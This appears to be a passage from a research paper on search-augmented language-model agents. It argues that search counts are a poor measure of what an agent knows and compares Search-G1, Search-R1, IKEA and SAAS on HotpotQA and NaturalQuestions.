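An agent that knows the limits of its knowledge should search less on questions it can answer from memory, but Search-G1 searches about as often on these as on questions overall. Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and identified those each model could answer with search disabled. On these, the 3B model averaged 1.06 searches per question, compared with 1.05 on the whole set. The 7B model averaged 0.91 on both. Search-G1 had instead learned to stop after one search. The 3B model searched more than once on only 4% of the questions it knew, compared with 49% for Search-R1.

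A search doesn't show that the model needed one. Three annotators examined 180 correct answers from each 3B agent, all given after a search. The retrieved passages did not support the answer in 17% of cases for Search-R1 and 5% for Search-G1. In those cases the agent had presumably answered from memory or guessed, but a count of searches would treat the answer as looked up.

The number of searches also depends heavily on whether the reward discourages searching. When Huang and colleagues removed IKEA's bonus for searching less, the 3B model made 1.86 searches per question instead of 1.07, with almost the same accuracy. It knew no less than before, but without the bonus it had little reason not to check facts it was fairly sure of. The training questions matter too. Training IKEA only on easy questions reduced the count to 0.49, and training it only on hard ones raised it to 1.44.

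Poor retrieval can raise or lower the search count. An agent may keep searching because it finds nothing useful, or a sensible one may learn not to search, as in the last row of the first table. A low count could come from an agent that knows a great deal or from one that knows little and has a bad search engine.

Search counts from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method. SAAS made 0.72 searches per question on NaturalQuestions in Tang and colleagues' own tests with the 3B model, but 2.12 in the rerun for *Search-G1*. The setups differed in training, search limits and ways of counting. A better way to test what an agent knows is to grade its answers with search disabled, then check how often it searches on the questions it got right once search is enabled.
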